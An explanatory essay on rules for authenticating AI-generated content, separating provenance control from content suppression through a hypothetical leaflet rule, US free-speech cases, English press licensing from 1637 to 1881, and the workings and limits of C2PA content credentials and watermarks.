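# Provenance Control and Content Suppression in Rules for Authenticating AI Output

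## Controlling who produced a text and controlling what it says

The provenance of a text, picture or recording is the record of where it came from and what people or programs have done to it since. Readers often cannot tell AI-generated prose or images from human work, so companies and legislators have devised ways to attach this record to AI output, such as a statistical pattern in a text's wording, a signed note in an image file or a notice on the page. EU law has required providers of AI systems to mark their output since 2 August 2026. In *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the European Commission presents this requirement as a way to help people recognise AI content.

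Legislators usually describe rules for authenticating AI output as rules about origin. Critics fear that the same rules can decide what people may publish. Either description may be accurate, depending on the rule, and some statutes contain both kinds of clause. A provenance control applies according to who or what produced the content, and a content control applies according to what the content says or shows. A viewpoint control is a content control that favours or penalises one side of a question. A rule that covers a whole subject, whichever side the speaker takes, is not a viewpoint control.

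### Three rules about leaflets

In a hypothetical farming district, the council has adopted a harvest plan and residents have begun to write leaflets with AI systems. The council passes a rule that AI-written leaflets must carry a notice saying so. This is provenance control because the rule depends on who produced a leaflet, not on what it says. If a resident and a machine write leaflets with identical wording, only the machine's needs the notice. An AI-written leaflet needs the notice whether it supports or opposes the plan.

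Suppose the council adds a harvest rule that forbids AI-written leaflets from criticising the harvest plan. This is still provenance control, because a resident who writes the same criticism by hand commits no offence. It is also viewpoint control, because AI-written leaflets may support the plan but not criticise it. A ban on AI-written leaflets discussing the plan at all, for or against, would control content but not viewpoint, though it would probably still help the council more than its opponents because the plan is already in force.

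Finally, the council passes an approval rule, under which only approved systems may write leaflets and the council can withdraw approval for "harmful" output. The wording resembles that of the notice rule, since it concerns systems and mentions no opinion. In practice, though, the rule can work much more like the harvest rule.

| Leaflet | Notice rule | Harvest rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
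| By hand, against the plan | No duty | Lawful | Lawful |
| By AI, for the plan | Needs a notice | Lawful | Lawful if the system has approval |
| By AI, against the plan | Needs a notice | Forbidden | Lawful if the system has approval, but the council may call it "harmful" and withdraw the approval |

American constitutional law draws similar lines, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Gilbert, a town in Arizona, allowed "ideological" signs of up to 20 square feet with no time limit, and larger "political" signs around elections. Signs directing people to a church service or similar event could measure no more than six square feet and could stand only from twelve hours before the event until one hour after it. Although the town took no side in any dispute, the Court held that the code was content-based because the limits on a sign depended entirely on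 its message. The Court called viewpoint discrimination a more blatant form of content discrimination, and rejected the town's argument that a code is content-based only if it discriminates between viewpoints.

The ruling is also relevant to rules that single out a class of speakers, as any rule about AI authorship arguably does. A lower court had thought Gilbert's code neutral partly because it depended on who was speaking. The justices found that it did not, and added that restrictions based on a speaker's identity are "all too often simply a means to control content". A law limiting what newspapers may print does not become neutral because it applies only to newspapers. By the same reasoning, the council could not defend the harvest rule on the ground that it exempts handwritten leaflets.

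Calling a rule "content control" does not condemn it. Laws against fraud and defamation are content control, and few people want to repeal them. American courts presume content-based laws unconstitutional but uphold them where the government proves that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result in Reed v. Town of Gilbert, would have treated content discrimination as a rule of thumb and not as an automatic trigger for that strict test. Provenance control can also be severe. A total ban on AI-written leaflets would treat all opinions alike, but it might silence many residents who write badly or slowly without help.

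### Permission beforehand and punishment afterwards

A prior restraint is a rule that forbids publication until an official permits it, as English press licensing once did. The alternative is punishment after publication, where anyone may publish and a court decides later whether they broke the law. The council could enforce the harvest rule either way. If it fines offenders, the critical leaflet reaches its readers and the author can argue the case before a judge. If it inspects every leaflet before printing and rejects the critical one, most residents will never learn what it contained.

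Some enforcement powers fall between controlling provenance and suppressing content. New York's FAIR News Act, which passed both chambers of the state legislature in June 2026, would require a conspicuous label on news content that generative AI has "substantially" created. According to the R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom*, a critical commentary from October 2026, the attorney general could seek fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones, and could also ask a court to stop continued publication. Both remedies come after first publication, but the fines punish what a newsroom has already done, while the court order would act as a ban from then on.

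The approval rule is an indirect prior restraint, because officials approve the writing system rather than reading each leaflet before it goes out. The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988) explains why this indirectness gives less protection than it seems to. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, let its mayor grant or refuse yearly permits for newspaper vending boxes on public property. The mayor had to give reasons for a refusal, and could attach any other terms that seemed "necessary and reasonable". A newspaper publisher sued without applying for a permit and won by four votes to three.

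The majority argued, first, that a publisher who needs the mayor's goodwill next year has a reason to criticize the mayor less this year, even if the mayor never abuses the power, and that no court can review an article an editor decided not to run. Second, where the law sets no standards for refusal, an official can supply a respectable reason afterward, so a publisher who suspects retaliation can rarely prove it. Yearly renewal made both problems worse. The mayor could judge a publisher by this year's articles without seeing next year's.

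The argument is arguably stronger when applied to the leaflets. A newspaper that trims its criticism to keep a permit silences itself, whereas a company that adjusts its AI system to keep an approval changes what every user of that system can easily write, including residents who have never heard of the approval office. The comparison is limited, however, because the Lakewood majority objected to discretion without standards and required neutral criteria for the mayor's decision. If the council could withdraw approval only from systems that omit the required notice, the approval rule would be provenance control with a severe penalty. Because the rule leaves "harmful" undefined, the council can use it to control content.

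### Instruments and parties

Real regimes rely on three instruments. One is the text watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices, detectable with a secret key. When several next words would do about equally well, a model normally picks among them using a random number. With a watermark, the key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Anyone who holds the key can later estimate how likely it is that the model took part in writing the text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a watermark of this kind that carries no information about the user.

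A content credential is cryptographically signed metadata about a file's origin and editing. The usual format is C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software can check whether the file or its credential has changed since signing, and whether the signature traces back to a certificate authority on the software's trust list, meaning one it accepts. It cannot verify that the file's content is true.

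A model licence is official permission to offer an AI model to the public. It differs from a software licence, which sets the terms on which a developer lets others use its code. A licensed-model regime is a system in which a model may be offered only after official approval or registration, and the approval rule is a small example.

These instruments place duties on different parties. Suppose a farmers' union writes its leaflet with a commercial chatbot and posts it on a social network. Under the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the company that develops the chatbot and puts it on the market under its own name is the provider. The union, which uses the chatbot under its own authority, is the deployer. Someone who uses it for a purely personal, non-professional purpose is not a deployer. The social network is the platform, which hosts the leaflet and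 can display it, rank it or take it down. Most of these laws exist to benefit the reader, and a regulator enforces them. In EU law the regulator is usually a national "market surveillance authority".

The division between provider and deployer matches the one between marking, which adds a signal that machines can read, and labelling, which adds a notice that people can see or hear. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, has one part on marking, for providers, and another on labelling, for deployers. The chatbot company would build a watermark into everything its system writes, and the union would bear any duty to print "written with AI" at the foot of the page.

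Watermarks and labels can be used separately, and they affect a speaker differently. Readers will not notice a watermark, and it has no consequences until somebody with the key checks for it. A label on a leaflet changes the leaflet itself and reaches every reader along with the argument. A platform that detects a watermark may also display a label on screen, whether or not the author wanted one.

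### Where people disagree

Four positions recur in the debate, and some people hold more than one of them.

Some see provenance as neutral information for readers. The C2PA says its credentials do not judge whether the recorded facts are good or bad, and Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*, calls such records an "evidentiary layer" on which other protections can build. Katz leads policy at Encypher, which develops provenance technology.

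Opponents of mandates argue that a compulsory notice is compelled speech, meaning speech required by the state, and that traceable provenance threatens anonymity. The R Street Institute makes the first objection on behalf of news editors, and OpenGlobalRights' *Regulation of generative AI must protect freedom of expression* makes the second on behalf of marginalised communities and people living under repressive governments. In November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a related bill requiring warnings that AI answers may be inaccurate, partly because it might conflict with constitutional protection of speech, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

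Others argue that the law should address harms such as fraud and defamation, whoever or whatever wrote the text, and leave the writing tool alone. Mike Masnick of Techdirt adds that a watermark shows only whether AI was used, without distinguishing between uses as different as ghostwriting and copy-editing.

The remaining position is that governments may properly police origin and content together. Its defenders can argue that a state responsible for public order needs both to trace harmful material and to stop it, and that tracing is of little use without the power to forbid. China's rules are the leading example. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), who strongly oppose those rules, report that they require AI systems to conform to "socialist core values".

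### Six questions for judging a regime

These positions are easier to assess against a particular law, standard or company policy than in general. Six questions, taken in order, cover most of what matters. A set of rules may be acceptable on five of them and still fail on the sixth.

1. What does the mark record? It may record only that an AI system took part, or it may add the date, the editing history, the model or the user's account. Information that nobody recorded is information that nobody can later demand.

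2. How much does it prove? Detectors miss some marked texts and flag some unmarked ones, editing can remove a mark, and people can forge one. If the council enforces its notice rule with a poor detector, it will fine some residents who wrote every word themselves.

3. Which outputs must carry it? A duty that covers all AI output takes no account of subject. A duty that covers only leaflets about district policy obliges an official to read the leaflet first, as in Gilbert, and content control then enters through the definition of scope.

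4. What happens to marked and unmarked material? Readers may simply learn something, or a platform may rank the material lower, or the law may forbid its distribution. The C2PA's own explainer imagines a government using edit records to check that advertisers disclose retouched bodies. The record in that example is neutral, while the law it serves depends on what the picture shows.

5. Whom does the mark identify, and who can read it? A mark that names only the model exposes no author by itself, though a provider's account records might. If the provider alone holds the key, readers depend on the provider's word; if everyone can run the check, so can an employer or a police force.

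6. Who grants permission, and on what conditions? The obvious case is a licensing office, but private bodies can hold a similar power. Katz points out that firms which build signing tools also help to decide which signers count as trustworthy. With a public licence, the conditions for refusal and withdrawal need the closest reading, since an approval that depends on a technical test and one that depends on the absence of "harmful" output may go by the same name in a statute.

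## Separating identity rules from censorship in the English press laws

The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* governed both who could print in England and what they could print until 1695, apart from a gap of six years. Parliament passed it two years after the monarchy returned. According to Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008), Charles II had pressed the Commons to hurry, blaming the liberty of the press for much of the recent civil war. The identity rules and censorship rules are distinct in the statute's text, although the same people enforced both.

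| Section | Rule | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody may print heretical, seditious, schismatic or offensive books | Content |
| 2 | Each title must have an entry in the register of the Stationers' Company | Provenance |
| 2 and 3 | A licenser must approve each text before printing | Content |
| 6 | The printer's name must appear on everything printed | Provenance |
| 6 | The printer must declare the author's name if the licenser asks | Both |
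| 9 | Anyone setting up a press must notify the Company | Provenance |
| 10 | Only twenty master printers may work, besides the king's and the universities' | Provenance |
| 10 | Each printer must give a £300 bond not to print unlicensed books | Both |
| 14 | Searchers may seize unlicensed or suspect books | Both |

### Names, presses and the Stationers' monopoly

The Stationers' Company was the London guild of printers, booksellers and bookbinders. An entry in its register recorded who held the right to print a work, and nobody had to judge the text to make the entry. The right was valuable because it was exclusive. A rival who printed the same book forfeited the copies and owed six shillings and eightpence for each, half to the king and half to the owner. Other clauses protected the trade more broadly by barring ironmongers, haberdashers and most other outsiders from selling books, and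 by stopping most imports of books in English.

The rule about the printer's name was an early form of the imprint, the printer's or publisher's name and address that a law requires on printed matter. It covered every book, ballad, chart and portrait, whatever its message. A printer who ignored it lost the stock, and officials could wreck the press. The same section made it an offence to counterfeit the name or mark of anyone with the sole right to print a work. Parliament evidently foresaw forged marks, though it was protecting the holders of these rights more than readers.

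The limit on master printers is harder to classify. It depended on who held the press rather than what was printed, but the preamble gave censorship as the reason, calling fewer presses the surest way to prevent seditious books. The Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London, who also licensed most books, chose a successor whenever a printer died or lost the position. The £300 bond tied printers even more closely to the censors. It applied to a person, as an identity rule does, but its condition was that the person print nothing without a licence. The farming council's approval rule would work similarly, since it also regulates the producer in order to control the product.

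### What the licensers did

Section 1 controlled viewpoints by forbidding doctrines contrary to the Christian faith or Church of England teaching, and anything that might bring scandal on the Church, the government, or any corporation or private person. The law could therefore permit a pamphlet defending the bishops but forbid a reply attacking them.

Licensing enforced this ban before publication. Senior judges approved books on the common law, and the secretaries of state approved works of history and state affairs. The Earl Marshal, the officer in charge of coats of arms, approved works on heraldry. Everything else, from divinity to medicine, went to the archbishop and the bishop or their appointees, though university chancellors could license books for printing within their own universities. The subject determined who read a manuscript, but every licenser had to certify that the text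 contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church, the state or good manners.

The certificate then went at the front of the book, and the licenser kept a copy of the manuscript so that nobody could alter the text unnoticed. A lawful book therefore carried the printer's name, to show where it came from, and a licence confirming that an official had approved its contents.

Two further powers joined identity to content. A printer had to declare the author's name only if the licenser, who had just read and judged the text, asked for it, so the licenser could let an inoffensive author stay anonymous. The search power also joined the two. The king's messengers with a warrant, or the Company's own officers with a constable, could search houses and shops at any time they thought fit if they had reason to suspect printing there. Printers who could not show a licence went to prison to await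 trial. If an unlicensed book also seemed hostile to the Church or the government, the searchers took it to the archbishop, the bishop or a secretary of state, who could suppress it as they saw fit.

Enforcement was patchy. Nipps (2014), in *Cum privilegio*, estimates that London may have had three times the permitted number of presses in the years just after the Act, and finds that unregistered titles far outnumbered registered ones. Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer whom the king put in charge of licensing in 1663, received dozens of warrants to arrest others. When most of a trade is breaking a rule, officials can choose whom to pursue, so the evasion probably did little to protect the government's critics.

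The Company used the same powers for commercial ends. Nipps describes a search of the printer Marmaduke Johnson's premises in which the searchers removed an almanac because the Company claimed the sole right to print almanacs. The complaint did not concern sedition. L'Estrange distrusted the Stationers as enforcers. According to Deazley, he thought printers and booksellers were the people undermining control of the press. The Act reduced the Company's role in policing the press but secured its members' printing rights, which seem to have mattered more to them.

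### The Star Chamber decree and the 1643 ordinance

Parliament had copied most of the Act from a decree of the Star Chamber, a royal court of councillors and judges that sat without a jury. The decree, reproduced in Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, already contained the licensers divided by subject, the twenty master printers, the £300 bonds and the searches. Its penalties were harsher than the Act's, and anyone who set up an unauthorised press faced the pillory and a whipping through the City of London.

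The decree also went further on names, requiring both the printer's and the author's on everything printed. The 1662 law made only the printer's name compulsory in every case. This was a concession to most authors, but it let a censor decide which ones to expose. The demand for authors' names was older than either law. Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008) traces it to a royal proclamation of 1546 against heretical books, which required the names of the printer and author and the date of printing. The identity rule in England therefore began as part of censorship.

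The Long Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in July 1641, and the licensing system collapsed. The number of publications rose from 848 in 1640 to 2,034 in 1641 and 3,666 in 1642 (Dobranski, 2012, *Principle and Politics in Milton's Areopagitica*). In January 1642 the House of Commons responded by ordering the Stationers to ensure that printers published nothing without the author's name and consent. A printer who disobeyed would be held responsible as both author and printer.

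This order required no licence. It gave authors some protection against printers who published their work without permission, and it gave Parliament someone to punish. Within seven months Parliament added a content rule that forbade false or scandalous accounts of its proceedings and let the Stationers seize the presses that produced them.

Licensing returned in 1643, partly at the trade's request. Journeymen had opened their own shops, and rivals were reprinting the Company's most profitable books. In April the Stationers petitioned Parliament for "severe Examiners" to license useful books and suppress harmful ones. According to Deazley's *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (2008), they warned that an overcrowded trade would grow poor and turn to unlawful printing. They offered to prosecute offenders, claiming they were best able to do so, and in return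 wanted secure property in their titles. Mendle's *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (2009) likewise treats the ordinance that followed as the joint work of Parliament and the Stationers.

That ordinance, as British History Online's *June 1643* (1911) reproduces it, set three conditions for lawful printing in a single sentence: a licence from Parliament's appointees, entry in the Company's register and the printer's name on the work. It did not require the author's name, but it ordered searchers to arrest anyone who wrote or printed unlicensed and scandalous works, and allowed them to break down doors if they met resistance.

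### What Milton accepted

John Milton published *Areopagitica*, the best-known English attack on licensing, without a licence in 1644. He had personal reasons to write it, since that August the Commons had told a committee to find the authors, printers and publishers of a pamphlet he had written on divorce. Milton argued that licensing discouraged learning, insulted authors and left the judgement of truth to a few officials.

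Near the end of *Areopagitica*, however, Milton praised an alternative. He told Parliament that it could get no better advice on regulating the press than its own earlier order, which he summarised as requiring that the names of printer and author, "or at least the printer's, be registered". If books came out in any other way and proved "mischievous and libellous", he wrote, "the fire and the executioner" would be the best remedy. The executioner was probably there to burn the books, since the public hangman often did this.

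Milton was referring to the order of January 1642, but his summary softened it. The Commons had demanded the author's name and consent, whereas Milton would accept the printer's name alone. He also described it as the order just before the licensing ordinance, omitting two that came between them. Dobranski suggests that the omission may have been deliberate, because those two orders imposed penalties for "scandalous" works without specifying who would decide what was scandalous. Milton's own proposal also left that unspecified.

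The passage shows that a leading opponent of licensing could accept an identity rule, but it is weaker evidence that such rules are harmless. Milton was addressing Parliament and had good reason to flatter it by praising its earlier work. He also tied the names to punishment, since harmful books published without them would be burned. He would not have extended toleration to Catholicism, and five years later he was himself licensing a government newsbook. The title page of *Areopagitica* named Milton but no printer, perhaps because the printer was less willing than Milton to take the risk.

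Milton also suspected that "old patentees and monopolizers in the trade of bookselling", who benefited from licensing, had obtained the ordinance on the pretext of protecting the Company's poor and its members' copies. The Stationers' petition suggests he was at least partly right.

### Why the Act lapsed in 1695

Parliament passed the 1662 Act for only two years, then renewed it repeatedly. It lapsed in 1679 and came back into force in 1685. In February 1695 the House of Commons refused, without a formal vote, to renew it again. The House of Lords put the Act back into a bill continuing various laws, but the Commons agreed a list of reasons for rejecting the change, and the Lords gave way. The Act expired for good that May.

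The reasons owed much to the philosopher John Locke, a close friend of Edward Clarke, the member who presented them. Deazley quotes Locke's 1694 commentary on the Act, which attacked the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers", whose monopoly over the classical authors had led to badly printed, overpriced books. The Commons also complained about restraint of trade, the Company's abuses and the same monopoly. They added that the Act had failed in its purpose and that the ordinary law could already punish seditious writers.

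Some of the Commons' objections were to unworkable drafting. The Act forbade customs officers to open a package of imported books unless a censor was present, a clause the Victorian historian Macaulay singled out in his *History of England*. The Commons asked how an officer could know that a package held books before opening it. They also complained that the Act set no limit on the fee a licenser could charge.

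The tract *Reasons for Reviving and Continuing the Act for the Regulation of Printing*, reproduced on the website Distant Reader, defended the Act by arguing that the press needed "both Encouragement and Restraint" and that the country had used similar methods for nearly a century. The argument from long practice was weak by 1695, because those methods had failed to keep seditious books out of the shops.

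Historians have often concluded that English press censorship ended for commercial reasons, and the list of reasons largely supports them. But the Commons also mentioned the "great Oppression" that a new licenser might bring, and Locke objected to licensing in principle. In a passage quoted in Free Speech History's *1695*, he wrote that a person should be free to print whatever he was free to say, and be "answerable for the one, just as he is for the other". He compared licensing to gagging people for fear that they might talk sedition.

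Locke instead proposed an identity rule that would forbid anyone to print or sell a book without the printer's or bookseller's name on it. The person named would answer for anything unlawful in the book as if they had written it, unless they could produce whoever had supplied the text. He thought the law should place no other restraint on printing.

Daniel Defoe made a similar proposal in *An Essay on the Regulation of the Press* (1704), when Parliament was considering new controls. He argued that a licenser would favour whichever party was in power, and that the press would end up serving that party. He wanted a law that stated plainly what writers must not publish and required the author's name on every book. If the name was missing, the printer or bookseller would be liable as the author. He thought a name on the title page would also help writers defend their work against pirates.

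Defoe knew the danger of being identified. The year before the *Essay* appeared, the government had advertised a reward and a physical description to catch him as the author of an anonymous satire, and he had then stood in the pillory. He published the *Essay* anonymously too. His case for names is perhaps best read as a choice between the risk of punishment after publication and the risk of suppression before it. Requiring names is the better choice only where the later trial is fair and the offences are clear, which is presumably why Defoe also asked for a precise law.

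### Imprints without licensing

Parliament eventually imposed a general identity rule in the Unlawful Societies Act of 1799, passed during the war with revolutionary France. The Act banned the London Corresponding Society and other radical groups by name, and it also regulated printing throughout the country. Anyone with a press or type had to register it with the clerk of the peace, a local official who was obliged to issue a certificate. Printers had to put their name and address on what they printed and keep a copy of each work for six months, with a note of who had ordered it. The penalty could be £20 for each copy that lacked the printer's name and address.

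No official read texts before publication under this Act, and the imprint duty applied regardless of the opinions a text expressed. An 1812 case shows the duty's political use most clearly. The poet Percy Bysshe Shelley had written a radical broadside, the *Declaration of Rights*, and sent his servant, Daniel Healy, to post copies in Barnstaple, Devon. The sheets carried no printer's name. Magistrates convicted Healy on ten counts, fined him £200, and imprisoned him for six months when he could not pay.

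A prosecution for seditious libel would have required a jury to consider what the broadside said. Because the imprint was missing, the magistrates could punish its distribution without arguing over its content. The rule's wording was neutral, but the authorities could choose when to enforce it, and they had little reason to pursue a harmless handbill that also lacked an imprint. The duty also deterred printers who complied with it, since putting their names on a radical pamphlet identified them for prosecution. When Shelley issued the poem *Queen Mab* in 1813, its title page named Shelley as the printer.

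Neutral wording also caused trouble for the respectable trade, because private informers could sue for the penalties and keep a share. In 1839 Parliament cut the fine to £5 a copy and ended the informers' suits by allowing only the government's law officers to bring cases, which left the decision to prosecute with the government.

An Act of 1869 then repealed the requirements for printers to register their presses and for newspaper publishers to give financial security against future libels. It kept the imprint requirement and the duty to retain a copy. A printer no longer had to report to any official before starting work, but a reader or prosecutor could still find out who had printed a pamphlet.

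France reached a similar arrangement in a different way. Since Napoleon's time, French printers had needed a personal licence from the state, but a provisional government abolished this requirement in 1870. The press law of 29 July 1881 opened by declaring printing and bookselling free. Its second article required the printer's name and address on almost everything printed for the public, with a fine of 5 to 15 francs for leaving them out. Newspapers needed no prior authorisation, but they had to declare their title, their printer and a responsible manager to the public prosecutor.

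The French law also specified how the names would be used. It kept a list of offences, including defamation and incitement to crime, and made people liable for them in a set order. The publisher or manager came first, then the author if there was no known publisher, then the printer, and finally the sellers and distributors. Locke had proposed something close to this, in which someone was always answerable after publication but nobody had the right to forbid it beforehand.

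Identity rules have therefore existed both with and without licensing, and the duty to print a name can read almost identically in the two settings. Its effect on a speaker depends on whether an official can refuse a text, whether searchers can act on suspicion, what offences the named person may face and who decides to prosecute. The history suggests that an identity rule need not lead to censorship, since legislators in 1869 and 1881 kept the imprint while removing other controls. But an identity rule can be dangerous even without a licenser, as Healy's imprisonment shows. It may also deter people from printing some things at all, and surviving books are poor evidence of what went unprinted. American courts have since protected some anonymous leaflets for related reasons.

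### Presses and models

The analogy with AI is weak in at least two places. A press reproduced words that somebody had already chosen. When a licenser refused a manuscript, the author still had it, knew what had been rejected, and could look for a secret press or a printer abroad. An AI model composes the words itself, so when a developer alters it to keep an official approval, users have no rejected manuscript to take elsewhere. The closest historical counterpart to such a regime is the twenty master printers and their bonds, but a bond could only make a printer turn work away, not change how an author wrote.

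The other difference is that some AI marks, such as a watermark like Anthropic's, identify a tool but leave the author unknown, which makes them milder than an imprint. Milton, Locke and Defoe wanted names so that a court could find a responsible person, so their arguments do little to justify such a mark. It has to be defended on other grounds, such as what readers gain from knowing that a machine took part. Their arguments and the objections raised by Healy's case both apply more directly to a mark that leads to a user's account.

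## What a content credential certifies

Under the 1662 Act, a lawful book carried both the printer's name and the licence. A content credential is closer to the printer's name, because it shows who or what signed a file's history and nobody has to approve the content first. C2PA does keep a default trust list, which is a form of approval, but it applies to signers rather than messages.

### How a camera builds a credential

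C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), sets out the rules. Version 2.3 is dated 5 January 2026, and version 2.4 existed by August, when Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026) linked to it. Under version 2.3, a camera that supports the standard does four things when someone takes a photograph.

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the photograph, such as the make of the camera and the fact that the camera created the file. It may add a thumbnail, a small copy of the picture.
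2. It computes a hash of the file, a short value that would come out differently if anyone changed the picture. It stores the hash as another assertion, which C2PA calls the hard binding.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key and attaches a certificate showing whose key it is.

The assertions, claim and signature together form a content credential, technically called a manifest. The camera normally embeds the manifest in the image file, and the hash excludes the bytes the manifest occupies.

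Each layer protects the one before it. If someone lightens a corner of the picture, its new hash will differ from the stored one. Replacing the stored hash does not hide the edit, because the claim contains a hash of the assertion that holds it, and changing the claim invalidates the signature.

A checking program repeats these calculations and classifies the manifest as well-formed, valid or trusted. A well-formed manifest follows the required structure. A valid one also has a signature and assertions that pass the checks. A trusted one meets both requirements and has a certificate that traces back to an authority on the trust list. The program reports separately whether the picture still matches the manifest.

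A manifest may contain very little, because only two of the 20 standard kinds of assertion listed by C2PA (2025) are compulsory: the hard binding and a record of actions such as "created" or "edited". C2PA's *Content Credentials* attributes "created" assertions to the signer, but not "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere, such as text that a person has typed in. If a camera puts its location in a created assertion, the signer is asserting that location. If the location appears only in the photograph's ordinary metadata, the signer is not responsible for its accuracy, though the hash may protect it from later changes.

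The signer of a content credential is usually a product. Since version 2.0, in January 2024, C2PA has intended its trust list for hardware and software. It has also removed the fields that identified people from the core specification, and naming the photographer is optional.

When someone edits a signed picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new manifest and normally keeps the old one inside it. The earlier picture becomes an "ingredient" of the new one. For an AI image, the ingredients can include the prompt. An editor may redact some details from an ingredient's manifest, such as a location that would endanger someone, but must record the redaction. The editor may not redact the list of actions or the hard binding.

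### Lost credentials and plain text

A screenshot copies a picture without its embedded manifest, and some platforms remove the manifest when a user uploads a file. C2PA therefore allows "soft bindings", which a checker can use to find a copy of the manifest if somebody has saved one in an online store. One kind is an invisible watermark that carries an identifier. Another is a fingerprint, a value that a program computes from the picture's appearance, so that a resized copy gives the same or nearly the same value.

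Version 2.3 recently introduced full support for embedding a manifest in an unstructured text file, as a run of invisible Unicode characters with a hash that covers the text. A newspaper could use this to show that an article is exactly as it published it. But if a single word is changed, the text no longer matches the hash. Retyped and printed copies lose the embedded credential altogether, so the farmers' union's chatbot-written leaflet would have none once it was on paper.

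Software support may also be thin. The specification still gives .txt as an example of a format where embedding may be technically impossible. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study from the same month as version 2.3, describes signed metadata for text as limited to structured formats such as Office documents and PDFs. For ordinary prose that people copy, paste and edit, a text watermark is a more plausible tool because its signal is in the choice of words.

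### A cropped photograph with a false caption

Suppose a resident of the farming district photographs the public grain store with a C2PA camera. Three bays are full and one is empty. An opponent of the harvest plan crops the picture to show only the empty bay and posts it on a social network with the caption "The harvest plan has emptied our grain store".

| Step | What a checker can report | What it cannot report |
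|---|---|---|
| The resident takes the photograph | A trusted credential, and a picture unchanged since signing | Whether anyone arranged the scene |
| The opponent crops it in a program that supports C2PA | A new trusted credential that records the crop and the earlier picture | Whether the crop misleads |
| Or the opponent crops it in a program that does not | A mismatch between picture and credential, or no credential | What the opponent removed, and why |
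| The opponent writes the caption in the post | The same result as before | That the caption is false |
| The network publishes a compressed copy without the credential | No credential | Where the picture came from, unless a soft binding leads to a stored manifest |

If the opponent uses a program that supports C2PA, the program may preserve a thumbnail of the original, in which a careful reader could see the three full bays. This is probably the most useful thing a credential can do in such a case, but it works only if the platform shows the thumbnail and the reader looks at it. The opponent could also redact the thumbnail, and the record would then show that it was missing but not what was in it.

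The caption is outside the image file, so the hash does not cover it. If the opponent instead types the same words into the picture's description, using a program that includes descriptions in the manifest, the caption becomes a gathered assertion. The signature then protects its wording against later changes, even though the signer has not endorsed it. A reader who sees the caption inside a trusted credential could easily mistake it for a verified fact.

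Even the first row certifies less than it seems to, since a camera can photograph a picture of a grain store. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can check that the subject was three-dimensional and not an image on a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers raised the same problem when Apple published the design of its own signed camera mode. A depth check makes it harder to pass off a picture as the real scene, but it cannot show whether somebody emptied the bay an hour before the photograph.

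### Valid credentials on false statements

An organisation can attach a valid credential to a false claim. If the council issued a signed video claiming a record harvest in a year when the crop had failed, a checker would correctly report that the video came from the council and that nobody had altered it. That result is still useful because it rules out forgery and leaves the council responsible for the claim. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes how the UK government is testing credentials on its own material for a similar purpose. The credentials can help people recognise genuine government announcements, but people still have to judge whether those announcements are accurate.

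True material often has no credential. A resident who films the failed crop on an old phone may produce better evidence than the council's video, but a checker will find no credential on it. A genuine credential can also lapse. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that a time-stamp from an approved authority lets a checker confirm that the signing certificate was valid at the time, even if it has since expired. A camera without an internet connection cannot obtain a time-stamp when it takes the picture. If nobody adds one before the certificate expires, the manifest stops being valid, even though the photograph has not changed.

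C2PA accepts in its white paper that a credential does not establish whether provenance data is "true", but on its website it tells consumers that they can trust the data "was captured correctly" because a trusted product signed it. In August 2026 Buchanan published an AI-made image with a credential that a public checker accepted as showing an unedited photograph from a phone camera. This image refutes the website's assurance, though it does not show how common such forgeries are. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski (2026) summarised a longer technical study of the C2PA standard and concluded that the standard was promising but not yet reliable enough for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

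### Microsoft's tests of combined signals

Young and colleagues asked which combinations of credential, watermark and fingerprint would justify a confident verdict on a picture, recording or video. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company generates a file in its own secure data centre, signs it, adds a watermark and stores the manifest and a fingerprint. They then listed the possible results of a later check of all three signals, allowing for errors and attacks.

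They found 60 combinations, of which 20 supported high confidence. All 20 came down to two situations:

- the file still has a valid manifest with a matching hash; or
- a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

Both depend on the hash. A robust watermark is designed to survive editing, so its presence cannot show that a picture is unedited. When the social network compresses the grain-store photograph, for example, a watermark might still lead to the original manifest, but the hash would no longer match. The checker would have found the history of a closely related picture but could not verify this one. Fingerprints are even weaker evidence, because two different pictures can share one and a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

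The study counted types of result, not how often each occurs, so the 20 combinations out of 60 are not a success rate. The researchers expected most files to have no credential until more companies adopt the standard. They thought sophisticated attackers, such as states, could defeat all three methods. On ordinary personal computers the owner controls the software, so an intact manifest may contain false assertions from the start. Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in its success, which makes the study's account of failures more persuasive than its recommendation to use credentials.

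The study also examined attacks it called "reversal", which make real pictures look synthetic and synthetic ones look real. Some need no false data. Suppose a supporter of the harvest plan uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from the resident's original photograph. The tool accurately records that AI edited the picture. If a platform reduces this record to the label "AI", readers may dismiss a genuine photograph of the store. Young and colleagues recommended showing readers which part of the picture changed, with a thumbnail of the original where possible, so they can see how trivial the edit was.

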